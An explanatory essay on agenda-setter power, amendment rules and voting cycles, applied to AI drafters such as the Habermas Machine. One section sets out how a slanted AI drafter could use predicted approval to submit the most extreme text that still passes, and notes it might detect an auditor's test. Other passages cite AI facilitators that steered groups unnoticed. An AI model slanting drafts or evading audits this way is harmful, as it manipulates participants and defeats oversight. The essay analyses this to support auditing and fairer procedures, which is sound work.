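If the drafter prefers the fallback to anything that could pass, they can simply write nothing. This keeps the issue off the ballot, a power political scientists call gatekeeping. Denzau and Mackay analysed it for legislative committees in 1983. Suppose last year's statement, at 8, stays in force until the group replaces it, and five of the seven participants would rather have 5. A drafter who wants 10 has no reason to offer 5, so those five never get to vote on it.

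Oregon's school boards could do the same when their fallback was high enough. Portland's was so high that its board usually held no referendum. Romer and colleagues report that the districts that held no vote together spent more than 99% of the amount allowed without one. If those boards had been trying to match the median voter's wishes, at least some of them would probably have spent noticeably less.

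Gatekeeping can also prevent agreement when participants are free to amend the drafter's text. Suppose the drafter's ideal is 3 and the fallback is 2. If the drafter offers a text, the participants will amend it to 5, which the drafter likes less than 2. The drafter therefore offers nothing, although the drafter and six of the seven participants would all prefer 3 to 2. Giving the drafter a veto over the final text instead would do less harm here. The participants could settle on 4, which is as close to the drafter's ideal as the fallback is, and it would pass by six votes to one.

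A gatekeeper's power depends on what the rules let other people do. *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (1987) traces the influence of US congressional committees to the rules on who can propose, amend and especially veto legislation, including at the final stage, when the two chambers reconcile their versions of a bill. It also notes that the House of Representatives has explicit procedures for weakening its committees' gatekeeping monopoly.

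A convener can act as a gatekeeper by never commissioning a text, or by announcing that opinions are too divided for one. An AI mediator could have the same effect without anyone intending it, if it is instructed to report "no common ground" whenever it predicts too little support for its drafts. Improving the fallback doesn't solve this, and may make it worse if the drafter likes the new fallback. The participants need a way to force a vote, such as a deadline for producing a text, or a rule that any three of the seven can put one on the ballot.

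## AI drafters that predict what participants will accept

A drafter who is unsure what participants will accept has reason to leave a safety margin, because a text that goes too far fails. A model that predicts participants' preferences lets the drafter reduce that margin. We can calculate how much the drafter gains in the seven-person example, with the fallback again at 1 and the furthest text that passes at 9.

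### What a better prediction is worth

Suppose the drafter knows only that the furthest text that can pass is equally likely to be anywhere between 9 − *e* and 9 + *e*. The drafter is risk-neutral, which here means caring about the average position of the result.

A text at 9 − *e* is certain to pass. Moving it up by a small amount *h* gains *h* if it still passes, but there is now a chance of *h*/2*e* that it fails. Failure costs the whole distance down to the fallback, which is 8 − *e*. The step pays only if

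*h* > (*h*/2*e*) × (8 − *e*), which means *e* > 8/3.

So for any *e* up to about 2.7, the drafter proposes the safe text, 9 − *e*. Above that, the safe text is so modest that the drafter does best to risk rejection and propose 5 + *e*/2.

| Possible error *e* | Text proposed | Chance of passing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 100% | 9 |
| 1 | 8 | 100% | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 100% | 7 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 92% | 6.0 |
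| 4 | 7 | 75% | 5.5 |

In the safe range, each point of error that the drafter removes moves the text one point towards 10. If the error is about people's ideals, each point removed moves the text two points, because the acceptance limit is 2*x* − *s*.

Even a drafter that predicts poorly doesn't return to the median. At *e* = 2.7, it still proposes about 6.3. If the fallback is 3, a failed vote hurts the drafter less, so it starts risking rejection at an error of only 1.3. A better fallback still restrains the drafter, but the group may have to reject more texts.

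### How the Habermas Machine predicts approval

Researchers at DeepMind built a predecessor of the Habermas Machine in 2022. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues trained one language model to write statements for small groups and another to predict how much each member would agree with a given statement, as described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science* in October 2024.

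Both of its parts started as versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model. The generator, with 70 billion parameters, learned from group statements that earlier participants had rated as high quality. It writes 16 candidates for each question. The preference model is much smaller, at 1.4 billion parameters. It reads the question, one participant's opinion and one candidate, and outputs a score. The researchers trained it on pairs of statements that participants had ranked, using the Bradley–Terry model, in which

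probability that person *i* prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*ᵢ(B) − *r*ᵢ(A))),

where *r*ᵢ is the score for that person. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. The system bases its predicted rankings on these scores. As *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out, it infers people's preferences over statements instead of asking for them. In the experiments participants did rank a few winning candidates themselves, but they never saw the rest.

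The generator learns to write statements that people rate highly, and the preference model learns to predict rankings. Neither training objective includes a position on the question.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of five. In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those written by one of their own members. The researchers had trained that member as a mediator and promised them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants endorsed them more strongly even when the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would outperform a professional mediator.

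The prediction step seems to matter a good deal. Tessler and colleagues wrote in their 2026 paper that the simulated election, which predicts participants' rankings and counts them, did more than any other part to win endorsement. Prediction mattered less in the 2022 system, where choosing among candidate statements by predicted approval raised agreement about a third as much as fine-tuning the generator did.

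The researchers also compared the small preference model with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger general model that was only prompted. The small model did better, which the 2026 paper attributes to its training on people's actual preferences. Gemini 1.5 is several generations old, so current general models may now do as well as the small one. If they don't, a convener with records of past votes has an advantage over one that just asks a chatbot.

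### The same parts with a different aim

A drafter who wants 10 could keep both models and change how the system picks the final text:

1. The generator writes many candidates, including some that lean the drafter's way.
2. The drafter scores each candidate for how well it serves the drafter's aim. In the example, this is simply its position on the scale.
3. For each participant, the preference model scores the candidate and the fallback. If the candidate scores at least as high, the drafter counts a predicted "yes".
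4. The drafter discards every candidate with fewer than four predicted "yes" votes.
5. Of those that remain, the drafter submits the one that best serves the aim.

This is Romer and Rosenthal's problem, with predicted votes in place of known ones. If the candidate texts lie at 5, 7, 9 and 10, a perfect preference model predicts six, five, four and three "yes" votes, and the drafter submits 9. Given the same candidates and predictions, a system that chose the text a majority prefers to each of the others would return 5.

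The procedure is an inference from the agenda-setter model. Tessler and colleagues did not test it, and their participants were not voting against a fallback. Step 3 could well be the hardest in practice. The preference model was trained on comparisons between group statements, so it can score a fallback that is itself a statement, such as last year's text, but it has no obvious way to score the option of issuing no statement. A drafter would need data on how people vote when that is the alternative.

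Relying on exactly four votes is also risky. Suppose each person the model expects to vote "yes" has an independent one-in-ten chance of voting "no", perhaps because they dislike a phrase, while the others are certain to vote "no". A text at 9 then passes only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A text at 7 is also expected to attract the participant at 4, so it can lose one vote and still pass, and it passes 92% of the time. The average result is 6.5 for the text at 7 and 6.2 for the text at 9, so the drafter chooses 7. Under these assumptions, 9 becomes the better choice only once each predicted "yes" is at least 92% reliable.

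### How well models predict individuals

Evidence from 2025 suggests that models fell well short of that. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* gave general-purpose models a participant's written opinion and an AI-written summary of other people's opinions, then asked them to predict how the participant had rated the summary. Correlations with the real ratings never exceeded 0.4. The rating closest to a vote was whether the summary would be a suitable basis for policy, and correlations for that rating reached about 0.30 to 0.35 at best. A small model fine-tuned on 3,600 of the participants' responses reached about 0.48 overall, which still leaves most of the variation between people unexplained.

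Some of that variation may be impossible to predict, because people aren't consistent. Bakker and colleagues had participants rate every statement twice, and excluded about a third of the participants because their two sets of ratings differed too much. Crowd workers hurrying through a paid task are probably less consistent than residents who care about the voting age, so a real panel could be easier to predict.

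Talking with participants can help an AI drafter predict their judgements. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), participants spent about 18 minutes in a dialogue with a system that helped them reflect on their values. The resulting personal models matched their judgements in a moral-dilemma task 65% of the time, compared with 53% for a baseline. The study had only nine participants, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) models each person's preferences as a weighted mix of features learned from many people, so adapting to someone new only requires estimating their weights. A drafter might therefore learn a lot about a participant from a handful of answers.

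More information about a person doesn't always help, however. Low and colleagues found that agents on the HABERMOLT platform with longer profiles of their users did not write more distinctive opinions and, if anything, wrote opinions slightly more like everyone else's. Distinctiveness isn't the same as accuracy, but an agent that makes its user sound like other users is unlikely to be good at judging the limit of what that user will accept.

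A drafter could also test a statement on simulated participants before the real vote. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to stand in for individuals in a group task and concluded that this was feasible. The task, like the Habermas Machine's, moves from written opinions to a draft statement, critiques and a revision. By their definition, a good stand-in leads the process to an equally good outcome, even if its words differ from the person's own. That definition would suit a drafter, who needs to predict how people will vote rather than how they would phrase their objections.

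Simulated groups can reach agreement more often than real ones, though. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle with AI agents, each starting from one participant's initial answer. On the most comparable measures, the AI groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had. Results from a puzzle with a right answer are a poor guide to arguments about the voting age. But if the same bias appeared there, a drafter who trusted the simulation would put more into the statement than participants would accept, and lose the vote.

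Good predictions may not be enough to guide the writing of a statement. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) found that a preference model's accuracy at ranking texts poorly predicts how well it can steer a language model's word choices as it writes. This matters less for a drafter that works like the Habermas Machine, which writes whole statements and then ranks them.

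These results mostly come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and stronger models may predict better. The drafter's lack of information probably still protects participants somewhat, but designing a process that depends on it would be unwise.

### Evidence of slanted AI drafting

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, studied a setting close to mediation. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide a donation budget of real money among three charities, and then each person made their own allocation. In the larger of two studies, with 675 participants, groups had either no facilitator or one of two AI facilitators. One mainly summarised, while the other followed a list of principles for spotting problems such as premature agreement.

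Allocations to one charity, the Global Fund for Women, were 3.8 percentage points lower with the summarising facilitator and 5.5 points lower with the other. Nobody had told the facilitators to favour or oppose any charity. The transcripts suggest that they repeated and formalised unusual proposals from participants, which made those proposals more prominent. The groups' consensus scores did not change significantly, so a convener who checked only those scores would have missed the shift.

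A satisfaction survey would not have detected the steering either, because participants preferred having a facilitator and often said it made the discussion more inclusive, although the balance of who spoke hardly changed. The analysis of allocations was exploratory and concerned accidental steering of a conversation, not a vote on a text written by the AI.

Tsirtsis and colleagues came closer to testing a deliberate slant. In a follow-up to their experiments on editing social media posts, they added an ideological viewpoint to the models' instructions, and the edits shifted in the expected direction. On abortion, the usual tilt in favour weakened as the viewpoint became more conservative, and eventually reversed. A convener could slant an AI drafter in the same way by adding one line to the prompt. But the result doesn't show how far a group statement could be slanted before participants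 rejected it.

Steering can also be hard to see in the finished text. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that AI agents influenced what groups converged on even when they took part as ordinary members rather than mediators. The groups settled on more abstract expressions, and people resisted AI-generated wording less when it was abstract. According to the paper, the outcome may look to an outsider like a consensus that people reached by themselves.

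Tessler and colleagues checked the Habermas Machine for slant in 2024. They used a second language model to place opinions and statements on a line from "disagree" to "agree", and 96% of the group statements fell within the range of their group's opinions. This is evidence against gross distortion, but in the seven-participant example the ideals run from 2 to 8, so a text at 8 would pass the same check. The researchers also found no evidence that groups whose statements leaned one way moved further in that direction. That makes it less likely that a biased model was changing people's minds, but a drafter can win a ratification vote without changing anyone's mind.

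### Using the same predictions for the participants

Better prediction isn't in itself bad for participants. A neutral drafter also needs to know what people want, and can do more for them with a more accurate model of their preferences.

Bakker and colleagues built several versions of this neutral aim into their system. If *u*ᵢ is the predicted approval of participant *i*, the system chooses the statement that maximises

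*W* = [(*u*₁¹⁻ᵅ + … + *u*ₙ¹⁻ᵅ) / *n*]^(1/(1−*α*)).

With *α* = 0, this is the average approval. As *α* rises, the least satisfied people count for more, and in the limit only the lowest approval matters. If approval falls linearly with distance, the average and the lowest-approval rule both pick 5 in the running example, because 5 has the smallest total distance from the seven ideals and is also halfway between the lowest ideal, 2, and the highest, 8. If the participant at 8 were at 10 instead, the average would still pick 5, but the lowest-approval rule would pick 6. None of these versions would pick 9.

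When the researchers tried different versions of the rule on real groups, they found no reliable difference in either the average rating or the lowest one. They suggest that maximising the average already took minority views into account. The candidates may also have been too similar for the choice of rule to matter. Tessler and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that the later system avoided exact duplicates but did nothing else to make its candidates diverse. A slanted rule would also have little effect if all 16 drafts were nearly identical, so a check for slant needs to cover the candidates as well as the rule that chose between them.

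An auditor could also use predictions to see how much each participant gains. The table shows each person's gain, measured as how much closer the text is to their ideal than the fallback is.

| Ideal | Gain from a text at 5 | Gain from a text at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | −6 |
| 3 | 0 | −4 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 16 | 0 |

At 9, the seven together gain nothing. An auditor who saw these figures, and saw that the drafter had passed over a candidate at 5, would have good reason to ask why.

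An outsider can't tell from the published statement and the vote count whether the drafter steered the text. A text at 9 that passes by four votes to three could come from a drafter who wanted 10, or from a neutral one that misread the participants. Telling which would require the participants' opinions, the drafter's instructions, every candidate, the predicted scores and the rule that chose the winner. Tessler and colleagues have published the data they used to train and evaluate the Habermas Machine, which helps outsiders study the system in general, but the data don't include the instructions a particular council gave its own copy.

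An auditor with access to the system could also change the fallback and rerun the system. A drafter that maximises participants' approval has no reason to change its text when only the fallback changes, but one that exploits the fallback does. Raising the fallback from 1 to 2 would move the exploiting drafter's text from 9 to 8 and leave a neutral drafter's text at 5. The test can miss some slanted drafters, such as one whose ideal is 7, which would propose 7 in both cases. It could also fail if the system detected the test.

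Participants can do some of the checking themselves. When Bakker and colleagues silently left some members' opinions out of a statement, those members agreed with it less than the others did, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. They rated its quality about the same, so a convener should ask people whether they agree with the text and not just whether it is well written. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports that critics of AI mediation commonly argue that endorsement isn't enough and that people must be able to trace and contest how a system represents them. Tessler and colleagues propose showing participants the model's predictions about them so that they can correct mistakes, and asking follow-up questions when the model is unsure.

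Both proposals would make a neutral drafter fairer, especially to people whose views the model tends to misread, such as those who write in non-standard English. They would also show a slanted drafter exactly where each person's limit lies. A participant who suspects this has a reason to mislead the model. Suppose the participant at 5 writes like someone at 4. A slanted drafter will estimate the fourth-highest limit as 7 and propose 7, which is 2 points from the participant's real ideal instead of 4. A neutral drafter will estimate the median as 4 and propose that, which is 1 point away instead of 0. On average, misleading the model helps the participant if the chance that the drafter is slanted is, in their view, more than one in three. A convener with a neutral drafter also has a reason to let outsiders inspect the system, because participants who don't trust it may give it worse information.

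## Letting participants propose amendments

The ratification votes described so far follow a closed rule, which allows no amendments. An open rule lets participants propose amendments before the final vote. Suppose the drafter again offers 9, with the fallback at 1, but any of the seven participants may now propose a change. The group votes between each amendment and the current text and keeps the winner. Once nobody wants another change, it votes on whether to adopt the result. If everyone votes sincerely, the amendments might go like this:

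| Current text | Amendment | Votes for the amendment | Votes for the current text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| 7 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

No further amendment can beat 5, which then passes easily over the fallback. The drafter's advantage falls from 4 to 0, and a bad fallback no longer helps the drafter. Other amendments would also lead to 5, because in this example the text nearer to 5 wins every vote.

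The group needs to allow enough amendments. If the rules permit just one, the participant at 2 can use it to propose 2. That beats 9 by four votes to three, because the participant at 5 is 3 points from 2 and 4 points from 9. All seven then prefer 2 to the fallback, so the group adopts it, even though five of them prefer 5. A single amendment can therefore give the drafter's advantage to whoever proposes it. A drafter who foresaw this would do better to offer 5 in the first place.

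### Dividing a fixed sum

Amendments work this well because the texts lie on one line. When a group divides money instead, every division loses to some other division. If five people split $25 equally, four of them can amend the split to $6.25 each and leave the fifth with nothing. The fifth can then offer three of those four a little more, and so on. The amendments stop only because continuing takes time and effort. A statement with several demands is partly like this, since it has room for only so many priorities.

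The standard model of such bargaining is in *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989). Under its closed rule, a random draw picks one of *n* members to propose how to divide a sum, and everyone votes on it. If the proposal fails, the sum shrinks and a new draw picks the next proposer. The discount factor, *δ*, is the fraction of the sum's value that remains after each failed vote.

Take five members and a discount factor of 0.8. Before the draw, all five are in the same position, and in equilibrium the first proposal passes, so each expects a fifth of the money. A member who helps to defeat a proposal gets the same prospect one round later, when it is worth

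0.8 × 1/5 = 0.16.

A member will therefore accept 0.16. The proposer needs two votes besides their own, so two partners get 0.16 each, the other two members get nothing, and the proposer keeps

1 − 2 × 0.16 = 0.68.

In general, if a proposal needs *q* votes, each partner gets *δ*/*n* and the proposer keeps 1 − (*q* − 1)*δ*/*n*. The derivation assumes that members act the same way in every round, whatever happened earlier. The survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020) points out that without this assumption, almost any division can be an equilibrium when the group is large enough and members lose little enough from delay.

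Under the open rule, a second draw picks one of the other four members after each proposal. That member can second the proposal, which brings it to a vote, or amend it. If the member amends it, the group chooses between the amendment and the original, and the winner goes into the next round, with less money to divide.

Amendment rights make a partner's support more expensive. Under the closed rule, someone who votes no has only a one-in-five chance of becoming the next proposer. Someone who can amend can make their own proposal immediately, so the proposer must offer them nearly as much as that opportunity is worth to get the original proposal seconded. With $25 to divide, the price of a partner's support rises from $4 to about $6.

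At that price, winning over all four potential amenders would cost $24. Paying three of them would leave the proposer with $7 and a 75% chance that the draw picks someone who will second the proposal. Paying two leaves $13 and a 50% chance, which is the better gamble. The model therefore predicts that the proposer will still leave two people out and half of all first proposals will face an amendment.

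### What happened in the laboratory

Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) tested both rules with these numbers in *Bargaining in Legislatures*. Participants recruited at two universities in Pittsburgh divided $25 in groups of five, in each of 15 elections per session. Everyone wrote a proposal, and a die roll selected one for the group to consider. Under the open rule, everyone then filled in a form to second or amend it, and another roll selected the form that counted. Each extra round cost the group 20% of the money. Participants got new identification numbers for every election, which made it hard to repay favours.

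| | Closed rule | Open rule |
|---|---|---|
| Elections settled in the first round | 96.4% | 74.5% |
| Proposer's average share in accepted offers | $8.30 | $6.21 |
| Next-highest average share | $6.62 | $5.47 |
| Two lowest offers combined, last five elections | $3.29 | $7.06 |
| Proposals giving two people $2 or less between them, last five elections | 65% | 4% |

The amendment rule changed the results in the direction the theory predicts, but the amounts were far from its predictions. Proposers under the closed rule took about half of the predicted $17. Under the open rule, proposers usually offered something to three or all four of the others, so fewer proposals faced amendments than predicted.

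At first, proposers made similar, fairly equal offers under both rules. Those under the closed rule then learned that they could give two people nothing and still win. Voters rejected every first-round offer that gave them less than $4 and accepted nearly every one that gave them $5 or more. The worst-off person's share had no detectable effect on their votes. Under the open rule, people who were left out could propose an amendment, and those offered less than $4 did so on all 35 of their forms.

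Participants got better at proposing amendments with practice. To win a majority, an amendment had to give at least two other people more than the original did. Only 53% of amendments did this in the first five elections, compared with 84% in the last five. Participants in a one-off consultation would be closer to those in the first five elections.

The researchers also ran a closed-rule version with 25 elections and a planted player who made increasingly greedy proposals. In the last three elections, proposers claimed an average of $12.05. But partners all voted no when the planted player offered them roughly the $4 that theory predicts. People seemed to treat an equal share, $5, as the least they should accept. A statement has no obvious fair share, so its drafter might meet less resistance.

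Other closed-rule experiments found similar results. *The determinants of multilateral bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2021) pooled the data from every majority-rule experiment on the Baron–Ferejohn model up to 2018. Most groups agreed without delay, and the most common outcome was a bare majority sharing the money, with the proposer asking for the largest share. When an offer failed, other members tended to retaliate against the proposer and their supporters in later rounds, a risk that a drafter who appears only once does not face.

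Letting people talk beforehand also brought the results closer to the theory, which benefited the proposer. According to *Legislative Bargaining Experiments*, members of five-person committees competed for a place in the majority by telling the proposer in private messages how little they would accept. A mediator that privately asks each participant what they would accept collects much the same information.

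### The cost of amending in larger groups

The open rule looks less attractive in a recent reanalysis. Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, point out that Baron and Ferejohn assumed anyone willing to vote for a proposal would also second it. But a member might prefer to amend a proposal and still vote for it once someone else has seconded it, because defeating it means another round of bargaining, which the member would rather avoid. The proposer can win that member's vote with a small offer, and needs to make larger offers only to a few members who might second the proposal.

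In the equilibria they study, when delay is cheap and there are at least nine members, the number of people paid enough to second is close to the square root of *n*. In a legislature of 51, that is 7 of the other 50 members, where the original analysis predicted 25. Each proposal then has only a 14% chance of getting a second. If *k* members would second, the expected number of extra rounds is

(*n* − 1 − *k*)/*k*,

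which comes to about six, compared with one in the original analysis. *Legislative Process with Open Rules* also finds that the original equilibrium doesn't always hold, and that larger legislatures can face large delay costs.

The open rule still gives a more equal result than the closed one. With 51 members and delay that barely reduces the money's value, the proposer keeps 51% of the money under the closed rule and 27% under the open rule. A member who isn't the first proposer can expect nearly twice as much under the open rule, 1.9% instead of 1%. But when each extra round halves the value of the money, the open rule wastes two-thirds of it on average and leaves all 51 members worse off than the closed rule would. The first proposer's expected share drops from 75.5% to 9.6%, and everyone else's drops from 0.49% to 0.47%.

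A panel of seven largely avoids this problem. If members are patient, the new analysis gives the same answer as the old one for groups that small, with three potential seconders out of six and one expected extra round. For bigger groups, Britz and Gersbach suggest that a small, representative committee could work under an open rule and then send its text to everyone for a yes-or-no vote. If the committee were unrepresentative, with only the participants at 6, 7 and 8, it would settle on 7, and the full group would pass that by five votes to two.

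AI systems can redraft a group statement in seconds, so the main drawback of delay is that it tries the participants' patience. That drawback could still be large, because someone who has given up a Saturday may care more about going home than about moving the text from 6 to 5.

### Restrictive rules in the US House

In the US House of Representatives, the majority party's leaders usually decide which amendments members may propose. They do this through the Rules Committee, which sets the terms for debating most major bills. Under a "structured" rule, members can offer only the amendments the committee has listed. The Congressional Research Service's *Offering an Amendment on the House Floor Under a Structured Rule* describes this as usually members' only practical chance to amend a bill on the floor.

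Fully open debate has become rare in the US House. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Don't Pop Corks Too Soon on House's Open Amendment Process* reports that the House had no open amendment process between May 2016 and 2023, when a bill on the country's oil reserve came up under a modified open rule. Both parties have restricted amendments. Bloomberg Government's *Influence Shrinks as House Limits Members Power to Change Bills* reports that the Rules Committee approved no open rules in the last four years of Democratic control, and that about half of its rules were closed. Virginia Foxx, a later Republican chair of the committee, defended tight control, saying a narrow majority had to be "extremely careful" about which amendments came to a vote.

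That explanation fits the seven-person example. A party with a narrow majority has reason to fear an amendment if a few of its own members might join the other side to pass it, and such an amendment would probably move the bill towards the middle of the chamber. But this is evidence about the leaders' motives. The size of the effect on policy is hard to measure because most rules are neither fully open nor fully closed, and leaders choose them with a particular bill in mind.

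The House also had practical reasons to restrict amendments. After reforms in the 1970s, more members took part in floor debates, the debates became disorderly, and the minority used amendments to delay bills it couldn't defeat. A small panel could have the same trouble. The participant at 2 prefers the fallback at 1 to a text at 5, so they might keep proposing amendments until time runs out. A limit of one or two amendments per person would probably prevent this without blocking the text at 5.

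A majority may willingly choose a closed rule, which bars amendments, so the rule doesn't always mean that the drafter has gained much. *Committee proposals and restrictive rules* (Banks 1999) models a legislature that sees a committee's bill before deciding whether to allow amendments. When policy has more than one dimension, the majority almost always chooses the closed rule. The result can still be almost identical to the result under an open rule, because the committee has to write a bill that the majority doesn't want to amend.

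A convener could adopt this procedure by letting participants decide, after reading the draft, whether to open it to amendments. In the example, five of the seven would vote to open a text at 9, because they expect amendments to move it to 5. If they thought an amendment session was as bad as a text 1 point further from their ideal, the drafter could offer 6 and they would let it stand. The drafter's advantage would then be 1 instead of 4.

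### Rewarding the drafter for expertise

In the late 1980s the political scientists Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel defended closed rules. Committees often know more than the rest of the legislature about what a bill would do. If the legislature can use that knowledge to rewrite the bill, the committee has less reason to develop its expertise. A closed rule lets the committee keep some of the benefit of its expertise.

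Suppose an obscure point of election law means that every text will have effects either 2 points higher or 2 points lower on the scale than its wording suggests. The two are equally likely, and finding out which is true requires research. The drafter's ideal is 6 this time, and the drafter dislikes doing the research as much as moving 1.5 points away from that ideal.

Under an open rule, the group would use the drafter's research to get effects of exactly 5, which is 1 point from the drafter's ideal. Without the research, the group adopts a text at 5 and gets effects at 3 or 7, which are on average 2 points from the drafter's ideal. The research gains the drafter only 1 point, so the drafter doesn't do it. Under a closed rule, a drafter who has done the research can write a text with effects at exactly 6, and it will pass. A drafter who hasn't will miss by 2 points, so the research is now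 worth doing. The participant at 5 ends up 1 point from their ideal under the closed rule, compared with 2 points under the open rule.

The argument depends on the drafter wanting roughly what the group wants. A drafter who wanted 10 would probably leave the participant at 5 worse off, even counting the benefit of the research. Under an open rule, that drafter would also have a reason to report that the wording was too weak whatever the research found, so the group would learn nothing from the report.

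*Legislative committees as information intermediaries* reaches a similar conclusion in a model where a committee stands between a legislature and a lobbyist. The closed rule is best when the lobbyist's bias is small or moderate, and the open rule is best when it is large. *Testing an informational theory of legislation* (Ambrus, Sándor and You, 2012) found some sign of this in Congress, where House bills with more biased sponsors were less likely to come up under a closed rule. This is a correlation, and party leaders have many other reasons for choosing a rule.

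*The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory test of the defence. Two committee members advised a legislature, which could make any decision under the open rule but had to choose between one member's proposal and the status quo under the closed rule. The advice improved decisions even though both members were biased, but it was less informative when their biases were more extreme. When the biases were milder, the open rule kept policy closer to what the legislature wanted, and this benefit outweighed any loss of information.

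The closed rule should do best when bias is mild, so this result counts against relying on that rule. However, the legislature had two advisers to compare, and a group with only one drafter might learn less under an open rule.

The defence is weaker still for AI drafters. A convener can instruct a model to research election law whatever the amendment rule, and the model doesn't need influence over the result as a reward. The convener could also publish the research separately for participants to use when they amend the text. The defence is stronger when the drafter is a committee of volunteers, who might reasonably object to spending a month on a text that others will rewrite in an afternoon.

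### Who amends, and who merges the amendments

Participants can send critiques to the Habermas Machine, but the system determines how those critiques are used. The critiques are not amendments, because participants can't put their own wording to a vote. To give participants amendment rights, a convener has to settle who may propose a change, who words it and who combines it with the others.

In a group of seven, anyone could have the right to propose an amendment. A consultation with 5,000 participants needs a filter, such as a minimum number of sponsors. In the example, at least four participants prefer 5 to any other text, so they could propose it even under a rule requiring four sponsors, provided they could find one another. Software that showed people similar proposals would help.

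Letting the convener decide which amendments are relevant, as the Rules Committee does, is riskier. A convener who dismissed every amendment below 7 as "outside the question" would get a text at 7, and could truthfully say that the group had amended the draft.

Many participants would want help with wording, and an AI system could provide it cheaply. But Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models can shift the position of a text even when instructed to preserve its meaning. A resident who asks for a trial in local elections might get back "a phased introduction, beginning with local elections", which commits the council to much more than a trial. Participants should therefore have to explicitly approve the final wording of their amendments. Using a different system from the one that wrote the draft would also be sensible, although both models may shift the text in the same direction.

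The drafter can regain the most power when merging amendments. Suppose the drafter opens with 10, and the seven participants each propose their own ideal. The drafter then produces a "combined amendment" at 9. All seven prefer 9 to 10, so the amendment passes unanimously. In the final vote, 9 beats the fallback, as before. The result is the same as if the participants had been allowed no amendments, even though they proposed seven and saw the draft move towards them.

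This works because the drafter wrote both texts in the amendment vote. The opening text at 10 could never have passed and served only to make 9 look like a concession. An honest drafter could cause a milder version of the same problem by averaging incompatible amendments. If one participant wants no change and another wants the vote at 16 in every election, a sentence about "exploring options" satisfies neither of them.

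Some merging is unavoidable, because participants can't reasonably vote on forty versions of the same sentence. The safest rule is probably to let any author refuse a merger and have their own wording put to the vote. In the example, it would be enough for the participant at 5 to refuse, because a text at 5 beats the combined amendment at 9. Authors can only make that choice if they can see how their wording was changed, so the drafter should publish every original amendment next to the merged version.

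The text also has to stay fixed after the last amendment vote. A drafter who may "tidy up" the statement afterwards has the same kind of power over the final wording as the congressional committees that help reconcile two versions of a bill. If the tidied version then goes to a yes-or-no vote, the participants are back under a closed rule and can't amend it.

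## The order of votes and amendments meant to wreck a text

In the example with seven participants, the amendments ended at 5 because 5 beats every other text. When the group votes on two texts at a time, a text like that wins in any order, as long as someone proposes it. But sometimes every text loses to some other text. Amendment rights then move power from the drafter to whoever decides the order of the votes, often the convener.

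### One group, three possible results

Suppose three residents are choosing among three texts. Text A proposes a voting age of 16 in every election, B proposes a trial in local elections, and C proposes no change.

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Resident 3 wants no change, but thinks letting 16-year-olds vote in some elections and not others would be worse than either clear rule. The rankings follow the same pattern as in the earlier three-resident example, so they produce a majority cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

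The group first votes between two of the texts, and the winner then faces the third. If everyone votes sincerely, the order decides the result:

| First vote | Winner | Final vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |
| A against B | A | A against C | C |

The text held back for the final vote always wins, because it meets the only text it can beat.

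Residents who look ahead can change the result but can't remove the convener's power. In the last order, resident 1 can see that A would lose the final vote to C, which is resident 1's last choice. By voting for B in the first round, resident 1 can get B instead. If all three residents look ahead like this, the three orders give C, A and B, so a convener can still get any of the texts by choosing the order.

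To use this power, the convener has to know what people want. Ten texts can be put to a vote in about 1.8 million orders. That is too many to check by hand, but a computer given good predictions of each participant's preferences could try them all.

### McKelvey's theorem

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed how far such cycles can extend. Suppose texts differ on at least two questions and people vote sincerely for whichever text is nearer their ideal. If every text would lose to some rival, a series of majority votes can lead from any text to any other. A text that loses to no rival requires unusual symmetry, such as five people whose ideals are arranged like the five dots on a die.

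*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to many other kinds of preferences. A series of votes can even lead to a text that everyone likes less than one they have already rejected.

Suppose three residents care about two questions, the voting age and civics lessons, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ideals are (2, 2), (8, 2) and (5, 8), and the current text is (5, 4). The convener proposes the other three texts in the table one after another. The numbers are the distances between each text and each resident's ideal.

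| Text | Resident at (2, 2) | Resident at (8, 2) | Resident at (5, 8) | Vote against the text above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 | – |
| (5, 1) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 7.0 | Wins 2–1 |
| (9, 3) | 7.1 | 1.4 | 6.4 | Wins 2–1 |
| (0, 8) | 6.3 | 10.0 | 5.0 | Wins 2–1 |

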